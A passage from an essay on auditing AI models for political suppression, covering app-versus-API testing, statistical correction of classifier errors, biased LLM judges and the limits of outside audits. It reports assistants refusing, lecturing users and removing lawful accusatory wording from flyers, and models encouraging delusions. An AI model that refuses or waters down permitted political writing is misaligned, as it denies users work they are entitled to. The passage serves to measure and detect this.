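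A fixed adjustment would not solve the problem either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) tested how ChatGPT responded to a simulated user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as encouraging the delusion, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 showed more in the app, though the difference was smaller.

Testing an app is slow. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours, and at that pace the 126,300 requests needed to cover AI Watchman's 421 topics would take 105 days. A company's terms of service may also restrict automated use. As a practical compromise, an auditor can run the whole audit through the API and repeat a random tenth of it in the app. If the app and API results differ on that tenth, the auditor should report the API findings as applying only to the API.

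Every result also needs a date and a full version name. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model name two months apart, its behaviour completely reversed. Short names can also misidentify a model. The Oversight Board refers to "Claude Sonnet 4", but the full name in its list of models shows that it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, in a version dated 29 September 2025.

### What each condition would need

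With these results, the auditor can apply the four-part test for suppression.

| Condition | Result the auditor would need |
|---|---|
| People want to raise the topic or use the word | It appears in drafts, petitions or leaflets that people wrote without an assistant |
| But for the assistant, it would have been in the text | The assistant loses it more often than human editors or advisers do, by more than chance and scoring errors can explain |
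| An identifiable group loses | Matched drafts from other people keep the equivalent content more often |
| No adequate reason or instruction accounts for the removal | The loss continues when the user asks only for grammar corrections and the claim is lawful and well supported |

The auditor can directly test some possible reasons for an edit. For example, half the requests could mention a court ruling that the mayor took the homes illegally. If the assistant removes "stealing" equally often with and without the ruling, concern for accuracy is a poor explanation.

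### When a good classifier gives a bad estimate

An audit of this size produces far more responses than people can read, so software has to sort them. To test the Board's classifiers, two reviewers independently labelled each of 390 responses without seeing the classifiers' answers. The classifiers identified 201 of the 206 refusals, a sensitivity of 0.976, and 179 of the 184 compliant responses, a specificity of 0.973.

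Suppose an assistant refuses 2 per cent of 10,000 requests. Classifiers this accurate would catch about 195 of the 200 refusals, but they would also flag 2.7 per cent of the 9,800 compliant responses, or about 265. The auditor would measure a refusal rate of 4.6 per cent, and more than half of the flags would be false.

Because the flagged rate combines real refusals with false flags, an auditor who knows both error rates can work backwards:

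true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.046 + 0.973 − 1) / (0.976 + 0.973 − 1) = 0.019 / 0.949, or 2 per cent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Researchers have long used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The correction hardly affects the Board's main finding, lowering its refusal rates from 14 and 34 per cent to about 12 and 33 per cent. Low rates are much less certain, because the classifiers' error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for this. With the Board's 390 checked responses, if 4.6 per cent of 10,000 responses were flagged, the interval for the true rate would run from zero to about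 4 per cent. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with only 184 compliant responses, so sending the assistant more requests would barely help. Checking 2,000 compliant responses, with the same share of errors, would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 2.8 per cent.

When refusals are rare, human reviewers work more efficiently if they read all 460 flagged responses and a random 1,000 of the others, mixed together so that nobody knows which were flagged. They would find the 195 real refusals among the flagged responses. If they found none among the other 1,000, the 3/*n* bound would allow for at most about 29 in all 9,540 unflagged responses. The refusal rate in this batch would then be between 1.95 and about 2.2 per cent.

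The formula can also give impossible results. The Board reported that Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for critical material, and a flagged rate of zero produces a "true rate" of −2.8 per cent. With about 400 responses from each model, a specificity of 0.973 should have led to around 11 false flags per model. The classifiers evidently made fewer mistakes on these responses than on the test sample, which combined results from seven classifiers for seven kinds of request.

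A classifier can also report zero failures because it overlooks an entire kind of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, concludes that a judge's report of no failures puts no limit on the true failure rate unless people have independently checked some cases. An obvious risk is that a classifier will miss deflections, since many look like finished work.

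### When errors favour one side

If a classifier has the same error rates on both sides' texts, it slightly shrinks any real gap between them. If its error rates differ, it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose an assistant refuses 2 per cent of requests from tenants and 2 per cent from homeowners, but the classifier's specificity is 0.973 for the tenants' flyers and 0.94 for the homeowners'. The classifier will flag 4.6 per cent of the tenants' requests as refused and 7.8 per cent of the homeowners'. If the auditor then corrects both figures with the error rates measured on the tenants' flyers, the false gap grows from 3.2 points to 3.4.

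*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a comparison of two models' answers to biology questions in which the automated judge marked one model's answers much more accurately than the other's. A correction that used the same error rates for both models reversed the result, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. An auditor should therefore estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and each political side.

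Repeated runs of the same draft tend to resemble each other, and the auditor also has to allow for this. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handled a similar problem by resampling whole scientific papers 10,000 times, drawing new values for the classifier's error rates each time. An auditor working with flyers would resample whole drafts.

### Judges that react to wording

Deciding whether an edit has weakened an accusation is harder than spotting a refusal. Auditors often use another language model to decide, and that model may react to the same features of language that rewriting changes.

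Grammar is one of them. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four small models how strongly they agreed with 239 policy statements, then put the same content into different grammatical forms, such as the passive voice. The models' answers shifted by roughly half a point to more than a point on a seven-point scale, which was more than random variation could explain. The larger models shifted less. The study measured the models' own agreement, not their grading of other texts, so applying the result to judges is an inference. But if a judge rated "Our homes are being stolen by the mayor" as milder than the tenants' version, the auditor would record a softening edit even though the accusation was intact.

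Some auditors instead check meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) tried four embedding models on 875 difficult tests. Each test had a person's opinion, a text with the opposite opinion in nearly the same words, and a text with the same opinion in different words. The models picked the matching opinion between 6 and 48 per cent of the time, while guessing would get 50 per cent. Such a measure could rate "Keep paying rent on 1 May" as a more faithful edit of the tenants' demand than "Withhold what you owe your landlord from May Day". An auditor could build the same kind of test from real flyers and reject any embedding model that fails it.

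The word "you" can also inflate toxicity scores. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared language models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Among comments that the raters considered harmless, Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12 per cent of those without "you" or its variants and 51 per cent of those with at least four. A single human rater flagged 6 and 10 per cent of the same two groups. Haiku labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

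Leaflets often address their readers directly. If an assistant cut the pronouns from a leaflet, as models did with the student essays on self-driving cars, the leaflet might score as less toxic even though it kept every accusation. And if one side's leaflets said "you" more often, they would seem to lose more hostility than the other side's.

The comments also show how such a bias can produce a false finding. Replies deeper in a discussion contain "you" more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while the human labels showed a slight fall. Correcting for Haiku's overall error rates made the false rise more than twice as steep, because its errors were more common in deep replies. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion worse.

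### Checking the judge with people who disagree

Using several judges doesn't guarantee a neutral result. *PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judge models with different political leanings, and their scores agreed closely. Yet on average they placed a deliberately balanced text 15.5 points to the left. They placed a clearly left-leaning text 50.1 points to the left and a clearly right-leaning one 62.3 points to the right. Without the balanced text, the researchers could have mistaken the judges' agreement for accuracy.

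Two other checks take little extra work. Abboud and colleagues hid the names of countries from their judges and found that the scores hardly changed; an auditor could hide the names of parties and politicians. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) gave its judges a definition of neutrality based on Wikipedia's policy, then repeated part of the test without it in case the definition favoured Wikipedia. An auditor who gives judges a definition of "softening" should also repeat part of the test without it.

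People still have to supply the standard, and it matters which people. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared its judges' ratings of political stance with those of three volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory, who could hardly represent both the tenants and the homeowners. The correlation was 0.63, so one set of ratings accounted for only about 39 per cent of the variation in the other.

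For the flyers, an auditor could recruit equal numbers of raters from the left and the right. Each rater would see two versions of a flyer in random order and decide whether one made a weaker accusation than the other. Raters would not know which version was the draft or whether a person or an assistant had edited it. The auditor would then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity against each group of raters, separately for the tenants' flyers and the homeowners' flyers.

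If the judge matches one group of raters much better than the other, the auditor should report the results by both groups' standards, because a single softening rate would hide the disagreement. For example, left-leaning raters might think that "concerns" severely weakens an accusation, while right-leaning raters think it only tidies the sentence.

Because human ratings are expensive, Yue and Vance's method oversamples the comments that most affect the result and are hardest to predict, then adjusts for the oversampling. In simulations, a thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false rise.

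The auditor should publish the prompts, responses, ratings and null results, along with the original plan. Some drafts are worth holding back for the next audit, since a company could train its model to do well on the published ones.

### What outsiders cannot see

The auditor writes every request in such an audit, so the audit misses requests that people don't make because they expect a refusal. Dahl's tally of decisions in New Haven had the same limitation. For example, after an assistant lectures her twice on balance, a tenant may write her own flyer or give up on it.

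A company's usage data could fill part of this gap. It could show how often people reword a refused request, abandon the conversation, or ask for a deleted word back. It would also show how many people use the assistant for political writing, which no outside test can measure. Kirgis and colleagues point out that independent evaluators must currently take companies' usage reports at face value. Because political drafts are sensitive, a company could run the auditor's analysis on its own systems and release only the totals, with someone independent checking the work. Even complete records would leave out people who never use the assistant, so an auditor would have to interview them.

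Outside tests also cannot show what a developer intended. Wang and colleagues list several layers that outsiders cannot examine separately, including the choice of model for each request, personalisation, and any processing of the finished response. With access from the developer, an auditor could switch these off one at a time and see whether the word "stealing" comes back. Testing saved versions from each stage of training would show when the model began removing it.

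That would identify the cause but not whether anyone intended the effect. To show intent, an auditor would need documents, such as the instructions given to the people who rated answers and the company's correspondence with governments. The Board has asked AI companies to disclose how they respond to government requests that affect their models' output. A written instruction or request to use milder language about mayors would be strong evidence of intent, but failing to find one would not prove the change was accidental.

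An audit cannot settle which words deserve protection, however much access the auditor has. Suppose an assistant removes "stealing" from 60 per cent of flyers and a slur from 95 per cent. Judged by those rates alone, the slur would look like the worse case of suppression. Many people would want the assistant to keep "stealing" and drop the slur, while others would object to both edits if the user had asked only for a spelling check. The test's fourth condition doesn't resolve this, because people's politics affect which reasons they find adequate. An auditor can report which removals raters on both sides accept and which they dispute. Letting the majority decide would be a poor rule, because most people may well dislike a small movement's words for its grievance at first.
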